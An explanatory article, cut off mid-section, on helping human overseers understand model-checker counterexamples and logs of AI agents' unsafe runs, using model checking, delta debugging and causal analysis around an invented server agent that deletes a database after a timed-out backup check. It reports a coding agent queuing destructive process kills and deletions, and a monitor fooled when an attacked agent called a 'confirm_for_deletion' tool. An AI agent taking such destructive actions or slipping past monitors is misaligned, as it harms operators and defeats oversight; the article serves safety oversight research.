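# Making automated evidence of an AI agent's unsafe plan understandable to human overseers

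## What is a failure trace, and why is it hard to judge?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and carries them out through software tools. Each action returns a result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Companies use agents to write code, maintain servers and deal with customers. Some of the agents' actions cannot be undone, so many deployments include a person, called the overseer, who must decide whether an agent's plan or action may go ahead.

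An overseer may have to judge either a plan or a trace. A plan consists of the steps an agent intends to take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) defines it as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ), each of which uses one of the agent's tools. A trace, which many papers on agents call a trajectory, is the ordered record of states, actions and observations in one real or simulated run. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) represents it as a chain of states linked by steps, each containing the model's logged reasoning, a short statement of what it is doing, a tool call and the tool's output. To judge a plan or a trace, the overseer needs a property, which is a precise statement of what must always, or must never, happen in a run. A failure trace is a trace that violates a property.

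Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which the company's coding agent tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) at once. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of graphics processors. An automated classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Killing processes is often routine maintenance, so whether this command was acceptable depended on which jobs were running and what had led the agent to issue it. A person asked to approve it would have had to find that information in the trace, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

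### A server agent that deletes too early

In this invented example, an agent's job is to free disk space on a server, and its plan has eight steps. The table shows a run in which the backup check times out.

| Step | Action | Result in this run | Has the check passed? | Status file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | A list of files | no | empty |
| 2 | Read disk usage | The disk is nearly full | no | empty |
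| 3 | Copy the database | A copy exists | no | empty |
| 4 | Compress the logs | The logs are smaller | no | empty |
| 5 | Run a check of the copy | Timeout | no | empty |
| 6 | Write "backup complete" to the status file | Success | no | backup complete |
| 7 | Delete the old database | Success | no | backup complete |
| 8 | Empty the cache | Success | no | backup complete |

As a safeguard, the plan allows the deletion to run only if the status file reads "backup complete". The safeguard is worthless because the agent writes those words in step 6 regardless of the result of the check in step 5. The flaw has no effect when the check passes, and nobody is likely to notice it then. But if the check times out, the agent deletes the original without knowing whether the copy is intact.

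The server's owner wants the agent not to delete the old database until the backup has passed its check. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this rule is written G(delete → verified). Here *delete* is true in the state where the agent deletes the old database, and *verified* becomes true when the check passes and stays true from then on. G means that what follows it must hold in every state of the run. The arrow means "implies", so the rule fails only if *delete* is true in some state where *verified* is false. Steps 1 to 6 satisfy the rule because they delete nothing, but step 7 breaks it by deleting the database before the check has passed.

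The notation also has an operator F, for "eventually". The property G(copied → F verified) requires every copy to pass a check at some later point. The run in the table also violates this property. A single state is enough to show that the deletion came too early, but the overseer has to read to the end of the run to know that the copy never passed a check.

### How a model checker finds the failure

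Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for one that breaks a property. The model is a transition system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that specifies which states each action can lead to from a given state, one or more initial states, a list of basic true-or-false statements, and a labelling that specifies which of those statements hold in each state.

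For the server agent, a state can record the last completed step, whether the copy exists, whether the check has passed and whether the status file reads "backup complete". Steps 1 to 4 each lead to exactly one next state. Step 5 leads to two, because the check may pass or time out, and both branches then continue through steps 6, 7 and 8. With the initial state, this makes 13 states. The model checker tests "delete → verified" in each state. It finds that the implication fails in one, after step 7 on the timeout branch, and returns the path to that state as the counterexample. A system satisfies a property only if all its runs do, so one bad path refutes the property for the whole plan.

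In a common variant, bounded model checking, the tool turns the search into a logic problem. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem for a path of k steps. A solver looks for states s₀, …, sₖ such that s₀ is an initial state, each state can follow the one before it, and the property fails on the path. Any solution is a counterexample. For the server agent, the smallest k with a solution is 7. The counterexample stops at the deletion, which completes the violation. The emptying of the cache appears only in the log of a run that continued past the deletion.

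Some properties have no such compact refutation. In *Model-Based Verification*, guidelines from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues (2001) point out that the tool gives no counterexample for a claim of the form "there is some path on which p holds", since a refutation would have to list every path. A claim that the server agent always has some way left to restore the database would include a claim of this form.

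An AI agent's plan can itself supply the model to be checked. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents whose plans are short programs in a restricted form of Python. The system turns the program into a state machine, in which a tool call becomes a state, an if-statement becomes two branches, and a loop becomes a free choice between another round and an exit. The model checker nuXmv then tests the state machine before any tool runs. The properties it tests have the same form as the server agent's rule, for example that the messaging tool is called only with a trusted recipient. When a property fails, the system rewrites the counterexample as plain-language feedback and sends it to the language model, which repairs the plan. A human overseer who has to approve the plan needs a similar explanation, but cannot try several repairs a minute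 as the language model can.

Ramani and colleagues use a language model to translate plans written in ordinary language into a transition system. Each fact about the world becomes a true-or-false variable, each action gets preconditions and effects, and an extra variable keeps the actions in order. This lets a checker handle more kinds of plans, but its verdict then depends on a translation of uncertain quality.

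### What a plan, a simulation and a log can cover

Evidence of a failure can come from a checked plan, a simulation or the log of a real run. Only model checking of a plan can cover all behaviours, and only those of the model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system. If the model of the server agent had no timeout, model checking would cover every path and find nothing wrong.

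A simulation runs the real agent in an artificial test environment. Each simulation yields one trace, and no number of simulations is guaranteed to reach a rare branch. Suppose the check times out in one run in 200. A hundred independent simulations would miss the failure with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The worst faults also tend to arise from rare combinations of conditions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with three simple parts: a path planner, a safety system that brakes when the car strays from its path near an obstacle, and a controller that limits steering at low speed. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the car could not steer tightly enough and drifted off its path. The safety system braked, and the lower speed restricted the steering further. The car could end up stuttering and stuck in the middle of an intersection.

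The log of a real run records only what happened on that run. Nobody can dismiss it as an artefact of a model, but it comes too late to prevent harm unless a monitor reads it during the run and stops the agent before its next action. For the server agent, such a monitor would show the overseer six completed steps and a pending deletion. If the check happened to pass that day, the log would look fine and would not show what would have happened if the check had timed out.

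A log can also be hard to judge because it leaves out relevant facts. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded agent runs with a monitor that had five general rules, each requiring an approval, consent or confirmation before some class of risky action. On runs of GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a public test set of attacks on agents, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of benign runs (36 of 123) and 79.2% of benign banking tasks. The logs contain no approvals, so a legitimate payment or deletion could never satisfy the rules, and the monitor in effect flagged risky types of action. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules at this level suit triage for human review better than automatic blocking. That is sensible, but the reviewers must then sort out the false alarms using the same incomplete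 logs. If the server agent's log left out the result of step 5, the safe run and the unsafe run would look identical.

### Why counterexamples are hard to read

The difficulty is older than AI agents. Engineers who check hardware, cars and aircraft software have had counterexamples for decades and have struggled to use them. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*, reviewed 116 publications on the problem and give five reasons for it:

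- A counterexample is often cryptic and lengthy.
- Some of its states have nothing to do with the error.
- Some of the variables within a state have nothing to do with the violated property.
- People do the debugging by hand, which takes time and invites mistakes.
- Nothing in the counterexample points to the source of the error, which sits in the model.

The server agent shows most of these on a small scale. Listing files, measuring disk usage and compressing logs take up three of the seven steps and have no bearing on the deletion. A realistic model would also include variables for free space, file permissions, log sizes and running services. With fifty variables, the initial state and the seven steps would hold 400 values, but the property mentions only two of the variables. The final state shows the symptom, a deletion without a passed check. To repair the plan, a person needs to know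 that the reassuring text is written to the status file regardless of the check, but the counterexample presents that write as one more successful step.

Failure traces are even harder to judge as raw output. Nikolaou and colleagues print a shortened nuXmv counterexample for a plan of only three tool calls. It runs to a sixth numbered state, and its lines set variables such as "recipient_tainted" to TRUE or FALSE. The reader has to know that "tainted" marks data from an untrusted source, then work backwards to find where the recipient's address came from. Real agents' runs are far longer. Wang and colleagues report that coding agents' traces often span 20 to over 100 steps.

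Researchers have mostly responded by changing how the counterexample is presented. In the review, 47% of the publications draw it as a diagram, 30% keep it as a trace and 15% put it into text. Few studies involve users, so for most of these formats there is little evidence that readers understand the failure better. The intended reader was also usually an engineer who had helped design the system, but an overseer of an AI agent may never have seen the model, the property or the plan before being asked for approval.

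### When the counterexample is wrong

An overseer who reads a counterexample correctly still can't tell from that alone whether the plan is unsafe. The counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it exposes a mistake in the model or the property rather than a real danger in the plan. In *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, Groce says the user must first decide whether the behaviour is a genuine error or an artefact of a poor specification or abstraction. According to Lewis and colleagues, a counterexample can result from an error in the claim, an error in the model, a potential defect in the system itself, or a combination of these.

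The server agent's counterexample could have any of these causes. The deletion tool may refuse to remove any database whose copy has not passed a check. If the model leaves out that refusal, the path in the counterexample cannot occur, and the model needs to be fixed. Or the old database may be a scratch copy that anyone can regenerate in a minute, in which case the path can occur but the property is stricter than the owner needs. Or the tool may delete whatever the agent names and the database may matter, in which case the overseer should stop the plan. The counterexample is the same in all three cases, so the overseer has to tell them apart using information about the tool and the data from elsewhere.

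The method predictably produces spurious results. Merz explains in a textbook chapter on model checking that limits on time and memory often mean people can verify only an approximate model, and an error found in that model may come from an inaccurate abstraction. To avoid missing violations in loops, Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately allow for more behaviours than the program has, and they acknowledge that this may block some safe plans. Their system also treats data as untrusted whenever it cannot determine the source before the run.

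Ramani and colleagues roughly measured how often this happens for plans in ordinary language. With GPT-5 as the translator, the checker accepted 93.34% of the valid plans on which it reached a verdict, so it wrongly rejected about 7% of them. Their figures imply that roughly one rejection in twelve was a false alarm. This ratio comes from a simplified benchmark with a particular mix of good and bad plans, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but the result suggests why an overseer cannot assume that a reported violation is real. On the same plans, GPT-5 was more accurate when it judged validity directly, without a formal model (99.59% against 95.89%), but it then gave only a verdict, with no path for anyone to inspect.

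Errors in the model or the property can also hide a real danger, in which case the model checker produces no counterexample. One rule in the security tests of Nikolaou and colleagues is described as "Human approval before strong action", but its formula tests only whether the plan has already called the tool that requests approval. A plan that requests approval, is refused and cuts off the machine anyway would satisfy it. Similarly, if *verified* in the server agent's property meant "the agent has run the check" instead of "the check has passed", the run with the timeout would satisfy G(delete → verified), and the model checker would report no problem. Kekatos and colleagues found a case of this in recorded data. In one attack, the agent searched a database, read from it, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then carried out a deletion. The monitor raised no alarm because it counted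 the confirmation call as an approval.

Lewis and colleagues recommend checking claims whose answers are already known, to build confidence in the model before using it to probe the system. For the server agent, G(delete → copied) should hold, since the copy always comes first. The claim that the agent never deletes anything should fail. If it passes, the deletion is missing from the model, and every reassuring result about deletion is meaningless. An overseer could read the results of two such checks in a few seconds, and they would help answer the question the counterexample leaves open.

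### How far checking reaches for language-model agents

A computer can easily handle thirteen states, but the number grows quickly. Lewis and colleagues give the example of four processes running side by side, each with three variables that can each take five values. Together they have 5¹², or nearly 250 million, possible states. Modern tools can represent much larger sets compactly, but this growth is still the main limit on what people can check.

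For agents built on language models, the survey by Dantas and colleagues gives the best picture of the current limit. They searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies. The verified systems in those studies handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies shows model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large body of code, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. The collection is incomplete, since a repeat search in September found ten earlier studies that the reviewers had missed and judged eligible. But more recent work does not obviously change the picture. The safe plan that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for their security tests has eight tool calls, as many as the server agent's.

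Size is only part of the obstacle. One system in the survey checks fixed workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but most deployed agents do not follow a fixed graph. They choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so the complete plan never exists in advance. If the server agent had decided to write "backup complete" only after it saw the timeout, no plan containing that step would have existed to check.

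The translation into formal language is another weak point, and Dantas and colleagues regard it as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems were well-formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Whatever the exact rate, a checker that works from a mistranslated property can report no violation in an unsafe plan.

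On long tasks, an overseer will rarely have a counterexample from an exhaustive search. They will usually have a log, often incomplete and still growing, and a monitor's flag on the next action. The log is cluttered in the same way as a model checker's output, and it guarantees nothing about runs that did not happen.

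## How can a failing run be shortened without losing the failure?

Three of the seven steps in the server agent's counterexample have nothing to do with the deletion, and logs of real agents contain far more clutter. A tool can look for a shorter counterexample, hide the values of variables that make no difference, or delete steps and check that the failure still occurs. Engineers developed these methods for hardware and ordinary software. Deleting steps shortens a run the most, but it is the hardest method to apply to AI agents.

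### Finding a shorter counterexample

The length of a counterexample depends on the order in which the model checker searches. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another, so the path to the first violation it finds may be much longer than necessary. A breadth-first search visits every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on, so the first violation it finds is as close to the start as any other.

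Suppose the server agent could retry a timed-out check up to ten times. A depth-first search might return a run of 17 steps with eleven timeouts, while a breadth-first search would return the seven-step run with one timeout. Bounded model checking also finds the shortest counterexample if the tool tries path lengths in increasing order.

Counterexamples are harder to shorten for properties that require something to happen eventually, such as G(copied → F verified). These counterexamples are paths that lead into a loop in which the required event never happens. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) calls such a counterexample minimal if the path and the loop together have the fewest possible transitions. The usual depth-first method does not guarantee a minimal counterexample. Other algorithms find one in polynomial time, but memory limits their use on large models. When the loop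 must satisfy several conditions, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Even the shortest counterexample can be long. *CIII* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examines a processor that handles numbers roughly one bit per clock cycle, where the shortest counterexamples can run to almost 100 cycles. The server agent's shortest counterexample has seven steps, because the plan always lists files, reads disk usage and compresses logs before it deletes anything. Searching through the plan's own behaviours therefore cannot produce a failing run without those steps.

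### Hiding values that do not matter

A counterexample normally gives a value for every variable in every state. A minimal assignment keeps just enough of these values to guarantee the violation, so that removing any one of them would lose the guarantee. Model checkers approximate a minimal assignment with a technique called lifting, which Su and colleagues use to shorten traces.

Lifting starts with two neighbouring states, sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ, and the input between them, such as "the check times out". A solver searches for a way to start in sᵢ₋₁, receive that input and end up anywhere other than sᵢ. It finds none, because the state and input together determine the next state. The solver also returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the values in sᵢ₋₁ that is enough to rule out every other outcome. The tool marks the remaining values as "don't care". It works backwards from the violation, so each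 state keeps only the values needed to reach the reduced state after it.

With fifty variables, the server agent's counterexample holds 400 values. Lifting could reduce them to 17:

- The final state needs two values: the last completed step is 7, and the check has not passed.
- The state before the deletion needs three: the last completed step is 6, the check has not passed, and the status file reads "backup complete".
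- Each of the six earlier states needs two: the last completed step, and that the check has not passed. The content of the status file is irrelevant there because step 6 overwrites it.

A solver's core is not always the smallest possible, so a real tool might keep a few more values. The overseer could now see that the status file matters at only one point, just before the deletion. But the run would still have all seven steps, including the compression of the logs.

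Su and colleagues built lifting into a system in which a language model helps prove processor designs correct. Even a reduced trace can be too long and noisy for the model, so the system gives it two tools instead of the whole trace. One searches the names of signals (the variables of a hardware design), and the other returns the values of chosen signals step by step. The model looks up what it needs to work out why a proof failed, then proposes an extra statement about the design that might make the proof succeed.

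On two processors, the system proved 43 checks that none of three existing engines had solved within five hours, although one proof exceeded the time limit. It proved none of the 33 hard checks on a third processor. Su and colleagues report no results for the system without lifting or without the query tools, so it's unclear how much either contributed.

The same arrangement could work for a human overseer, who would get a short trace and could ask for the rest. The overseer of the server agent could look up the status file and see it change at step 6, but they would first have to suspect that file.

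### Deleting steps with ddmin

The standard method for deleting steps is the ddmin algorithm, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed for programs that crash (*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, 2002). One of their cases, a recording of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser, closely resembles an agent's trace. In 82 automated test runs, ddmin reduced these actions, which included mouse movements and key presses, to three: press Alt+P to open the print dialog, press the mouse button on "Print", and release it.

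The algorithm takes a set of elements c and an automatic test. For any subset of c, the test returns "fail" if the original failure occurs, "pass" if it does not, and "unresolved" if the outcome is unclear, for example because the shortened input is invalid. The whole set has to fail and the empty set has to pass. Starting with n = 2, ddmin proceeds as follows:

1. Split c into n parts of about equal size and test each part alone. If a part fails, make it the new c, set n to 2 and start again.
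2. If no part fails, remove each part in turn and test what is left of c. If a remainder fails, make it the new c, lower n by one (but not below 2) and start again.
3. If no remainder fails and n is smaller than the number of elements in c, double n, up to that number, and start again.
4. Otherwise, stop and return c.

The result c is 1-minimal, meaning that test(c \ {δ}) ≠ fail for every element δ in c. This holds because the algorithm stops only when every part is a single element and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

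A 1-minimal result is not necessarily the smallest one. Suppose an agent locks a file and later unlocks it. Removing only the lock makes the unlock command crash the run, and removing only the unlock command blocks a later deletion. The result may then keep both steps even though removing them together would preserve the failure. Finding the smallest failing subset by testing alone could take up to 2^|c| tests, where |c| is the number of elements. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses ddmin to shorten the skill descriptions that agents read, avoids the problem by assuming that a subset that meets the test still meets it when elements are added. Under this assumption, no smaller part of a 1-minimal set can meet the test.

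Zeller and Hildebrandt prove that ddmin needs |c|² + 3|c| tests in the worst case. First, every test is unresolved until the parts are single elements, which takes at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2|c| = 4|c| tests. The algorithm then removes one element at a time and always tries the removable one last, which takes another 2(|c| − 1) + 2(|c| − 2) + … + 2 = |c|² − |c| tests. In the best case, one element causes the failure and every subset that contains it fails, so the algorithm works as a binary search and needs at most 2 log₂|c| tests. For eight steps, the worst case takes 88 tests and the best case takes at most 6.

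Removing the last few elements can take a very large number of tests. In one experiment, Zeller and Hildebrandt fed a million random characters to a Unix program that crashed on them. ddmin cut the input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more. In *Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyse a faster variant that estimates how likely each element is to be needed and tries to remove the least likely ones first. Its results are not guaranteed to be 1-minimal, but that seems a reasonable trade for an overseer, who will hardly mind one unnecessary step.

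### The server agent's run under ddmin

For the server agent, ddmin's test runs the chosen steps in order on a disposable copy of the server where the check always times out. The test returns "fail" if the old database is deleted while *verified* is false. As before, the safeguard blocks step 7 unless the status file contains "backup complete".

| Test | Steps carried out | Result | Consequence |
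|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | fail | Keep only 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | pass | |
| 4 | 7, 8 | pass (safeguard blocks step 7) | Split into single steps |
| 5–8 | 5; 6; 7; 8 (each alone) | pass | Try removing single steps |
| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | fail | Drop step 5 |
| 10 | 6, 8 | pass | |
| 11 | 6, 7 | fail | Drop step 8 and stop |

After eleven tests, ddmin returns steps 6 and 7, in which the agent writes "backup complete" and then deletes the database. Both steps are needed to reproduce the failure, because the safeguard blocks the deletion if step 6 is removed, and step 7 is the deletion itself.

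### Why a minimal failing run is not yet an explanation

The algorithm was able to drop the timed-out check, step 5, because *verified* is false whether the check times out or never runs. An overseer who saw only steps 6 and 7 might conclude that the agent had forgotten to check the backup, and send the plan back to have a check added. But the plan already has one. Step 6 needs to depend on the result of step 5, and the overseer can't see that from a run without step 5.

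The plan also cannot produce the two-step run, because the plan always includes the check. The seven-step counterexample is longer, but the plan can produce it. So steps 6 and 7 are enough to produce the violation under the test's conditions, but they may not be what caused it in the original run.

A shortened input can produce a different failure from the original, which Zeller and Hildebrandt call a "precision effect". A stricter test of whether the failure is the same can preserve more of the input. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which 1,000 random characters crashed a text formatter. When any crash counted as a failure, ddmin left only a few characters, but when the program also had to crash at the same place in its code, more than fifty remained.

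For the server agent, the test could require the deletion to follow a check that timed out. If checking a copy that doesn't exist gives "file not found" instead of a timeout, ddmin would return {3, 5, 6, 7}, which contains all the steps needed to understand the failure. But whoever wrote that test would already have to know that the timeout mattered.

Safety rules are especially prone to this effect because many of them allow an action only after a precaution. Removing the precaution from the run creates a violation that never happened. Suppose a simpler agent checks backups A and B, then deletes both originals. The check of A passes, but the check of B times out. ddmin tests the second half of this run, which contains only the two deletions, and finds a violation. It then tests the deletion of A alone and again finds a violation, because the check of A is no longer in the run. ddmin stops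 there, and the overseer receives the safe deletion as the minimal violation. To prevent this, the test has to require the same violation as in the original run, here the deletion of B.

### What changes when the program is an AI agent

Each test requires another run, and three of the eleven tests in the table delete the database, so the tests can't be run on the real server. Removing lines from the log and applying the property to the rest would avoid the reruns and take almost no time. But the safeguard could not block anything, so the algorithm would end at {7} after five tests, and the overseer would learn only that the agent deleted the database.

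An agent also chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, whereas Mozilla's recorded clicks stayed the same whatever ddmin removed. If a tool removes the timeout from an agent's history and lets the agent continue, the agent may run the check again or do something new, and the result is no longer a shortened version of the original run. The tool can instead carry out the remaining recorded actions unchanged, as in the table. This tests how the server responds to those actions, but not whether the agent would ever choose them. Replaying an agent's run faithfully is a separate problem.

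Test results also depend on chance. The same agent in the same situation may fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a single unlucky test can make ddmin discard a step that matters. The classical algorithm assumes that a test always gives the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) presents versions without that assumption for systems such as elevator controllers, which have the same problem.

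Repeating each test and counting failures works best when the failure is frequent. Suppose a subset counts as failing if at least three of five reruns fail. A subset that fails 90% of the time would be misjudged in fewer than 1% of cases, but one that fails half the time would be counted as failing only half the time. The eleven tests for the server agent would also become 55 runs. If the timeout occurred only once in 200 runs, even the full plan would almost never reach three failures in five. For a rare but dangerous failure, the tester has to force the rare condition, as the test above does by making every check time out.

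### Shortening the input to a language model

Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) use such a threshold in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* to shorten a language model's input. Their tool puts a unique marker around each sentence or paragraph and instructs the model to cite the markers in its reasoning. When the answer is wrong, a variant of ddmin searches for a small set of cited passages that still produces it. To test a subset, the tool writes the beginning of the model's response with only those citations and has the model finish it. A subset counts as failing if more than K of N trials give the wrong answer.

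The method depends on the citations, so Zhu and colleagues tested them with questions about an invented family. With only the cited passages, all eleven models answered every question correctly. Without those passages, ten models answered at most 5% correctly. The eleventh answered 23.3% correctly, because it found longer routes through the family tree. In a separate test with planted errors, the algorithm reduced 13 cited passages to seven, including the planted ones.

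The tool was also useful on a real system, a service at Amazon Web Services that compared contracts with customer data and kept reporting that identical account numbers differed. The model cited 21 of the 502 marked paragraphs in its input, and ddmin reduced those to three in 28 runs: an instruction that 12-digit account numbers must match strictly, an extract from the contract and an extract from the data. The account number had hyphens in only one of the extracts. Most of the reduction came from the model's own citations, and ddmin could not have recovered a paragraph that influenced the model but was not cited.

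For intermittent errors, Zhu and colleagues score passages instead of deleting them. They run the same input several times and compute, for each passage, the share of failing runs that cite it minus the share of passing runs that cite it. A score of +1 means that every failing run cites the passage and no passing run does, and −1 means the reverse. At Amazon, these scores led developers to an instruction that did not specify whether a contract or its amendment took precedence. After a coding agent used the highest-scoring passages to add a rule on precedence, all ten runs gave the right answer.

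The same formula, applied to the results of the server agent's steps, would give nearly the opposite of ddmin's answer. The timeout would score +1, because it occurs in every unsafe run and no safe one. Steps 6 and 7 would score 0, because they occur in all runs. The scores would therefore highlight the timeout but not the unconditional write to the status file, whereas ddmin keeps the write and drops the timeout. An overseer needs to know about both the write and the timeout to understand the flaw.

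### Shortening an agent's code changes

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) also deletes steps from the runs of real agents, but its purpose is to shorten their code changes. Coding agents often try several fixes before one works, and leftovers of the failed attempts stay in the final code. In one repair of a memory leak in the Linux kernel, an agent changed 21 lines when three would have been enough. TRIM removes such leftovers from successful repairs. Because it tests only whether the repair still works, it produces no evidence about safety violations.

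To shorten an agent's code change, TRIM first tries to remove everything the agent changed between one test run and the next, then all remaining changes to a file, and finally single edits. It keeps a removal if the tests still pass and the code change gets shorter. Its thorough version repeats each stage until it can remove nothing more. Across four coding agents and 293 kernel bugs, this removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines.

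Mathai and colleagues compared TRIM with two alternatives, one of which was to have an agent shorten the code change itself, with access to the same tests. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash removed only 2.1% to 13.4% of the change, and between 3.8% and 44.9% of their attempts were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the change became longer. They removed the most, and produced the most invalid results, when they saw only the record of the repair. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to rerun any evidence that a language model has shortened before showing it to an overseer.

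The other alternative was delta debugging on blocks of the final code, without the repair history. On one agent's repairs, it removed about as much as TRIM (31.5% against 32.9%) but needed about 5,200 test runs instead of 2,600. At roughly 30 minutes per run, TRIM saved about 1,300 hours. The same idea should help with unsafe runs, since a tool could first try removing whole phases of an agent's work, such as the server agent's survey of the disk, and then single steps.

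TRIM also shows that shortening a result reliably preserves only what the test measures. On a second benchmark, of general Python repairs, 327 of 330 shortened repairs still passed a set of hidden tests. The other three had lost something the agent's own tests didn't cover, much as the server agent's run lost its check.

### Has anyone shortened an unsafe run?

No published work seems to take a run in which an AI agent broke a safety rule and reduce that run to a minimal one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides research on debugging agents from their traces into managing the traces, analysing failures and repairing the agent, with no area for shortening runs.

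The closest work is *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software that connects a model to its tools and includes a study of 298 failed runs. A supervisor component proposes a subset of a run's steps, and the system accepts it if the same tests fail on replay. The median failed run had 129 steps, and eight were enough to reproduce its failure. ddmin could need up to 17,028 tests for a run of that length, whereas most of the accepted subsets were the supervisor's first proposal. An accepted subset reproduces the failure but may still contain unnecessary steps. The system found no acceptable subset for about a fifth of the failed runs.

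These are failures to complete a task, which may be easier to reproduce than safety violations. A coding task fails by default if the agent does nothing, so a subset can sometimes fail the same tests by leaving work out. Missing work can't be the whole explanation, because in one example a run of 103 steps shrank to 12 that failed exactly the same 14 tests, and six of those 12 wrote something. A safety violation such as an early deletion requires the agent to act, so an empty run would never reproduce it. A tool for unsafe runs could use the same kind of replay, with a monitor for the safety property in place of the task's tests. The monitor would have to identify which action broke the rule, or the tool could attribute the violation to a safe one, as ddmin did with backup A.

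## Which details of a counterexample caused the violation?

ddmin reduced the server agent's run to steps 6 and 7 and dropped the timed-out check, although the database would have been safe if the check had passed. An overseer who has to decide what to change also needs to know which events the violation depended on in the original run. Such events are called actual causes, and several tools can mark them in a counterexample.

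### The but-for test

Under the simplest test of causation, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test often works well. If the server agent had not written "backup complete" in step 6, the safeguard would have blocked the deletion, so writing this was a cause of the violation.

The but-for test fails when two events are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a nightly script also writes "backup complete" to the status file before step 7. If either the script's write or the agent's write in step 6 were removed, the other would still allow the deletion. Neither write passes the test, so a list of causes based on it would not mention the status file, even though the deletion required at least one of the two writes.

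### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this problem by also testing dependence in altered circumstances, called contingencies. Step 6 counts as a cause because the violation would have depended on it if the script had not run.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, sets out the definition in the form that researchers have applied to counterexamples. It starts from a causal model, which contains exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the other variables. The equations must not be circular. For the server agent with the extra script, the main ones are:

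- The status file reads "backup complete" if step 6 or the script writes it.
- The deletion happens if the agent attempts step 7 and the status file reads "backup complete".
- *verified* is true if the check passes.
- The violation occurs if the deletion happens and *verified* is false.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, and the other equations then determine what follows. An event X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

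- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in the actual run.
- AC2: There is a way to divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and to choose new values x′ for X and w for W, such that (a) φ is false when X is x′ and W is w, and (b) φ stays true when X keeps its value x, even if any part of W takes its values from w and any other variables in Z stay at their actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC2.

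To test step 6, let X be the agent's write and W the script's write. If neither the agent nor the script writes, the status file stays empty and the safeguard blocks the deletion, so (a) holds. If the agent writes, the violation occurs whether or not the script also writes, so (b) holds too. Part (b) rules out contingencies that would have prevented the violation by themselves. The agent's write is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the script's.

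The result depends on what the model includes. In a standard example that Chockler repeats, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only who threw, both throws count as causes, although most people would say that Billy's was not one. Adding variables for the order of the hits corrects this. Similarly, if the nightly script wrote to the status file only after the deletion, a model without the order of events would wrongly count that write as a cause.

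Causes can also differ in how much they matter. Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote has responsibility 1. In an 11 to 0 win, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. With the extra script, the two writes each have responsibility 1/2, and the timeout and the deletion each have responsibility 1. A tool could use these numbers to rank causes for an overseer, but Chockler warns that the full computation is intractable for all but very small systems.

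Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that a contingency may only hold variables at their actual values. Because the script did write to the file, the revised test does not allow a contingency in which it did not. The two writes together therefore count as one cause, but neither counts as a cause alone. This helps an overseer by making clear that both writes need attention.

### Red dots on a trace

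Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, adapted Halpern and Pearl's definition for RuleBase PE, IBM's tool for checking hardware designs. They treat a counterexample as a table with a row for each variable and a column for each state. The tool puts a red dot on every value that is a cause of the first violation, according to these definitions:

1. A value is a bottom value if it works against the property. This means that it is false where the property needs the variable to be true, or true where the property needs it to be false.
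2. A value is critical if flipping it alone is enough for the trace up to the first violation to no longer violate the property.
3. A bottom value is a cause if it is critical, or if it becomes critical once some set A of other bottom values has been flipped. Flipping A alone must leave the property violated.

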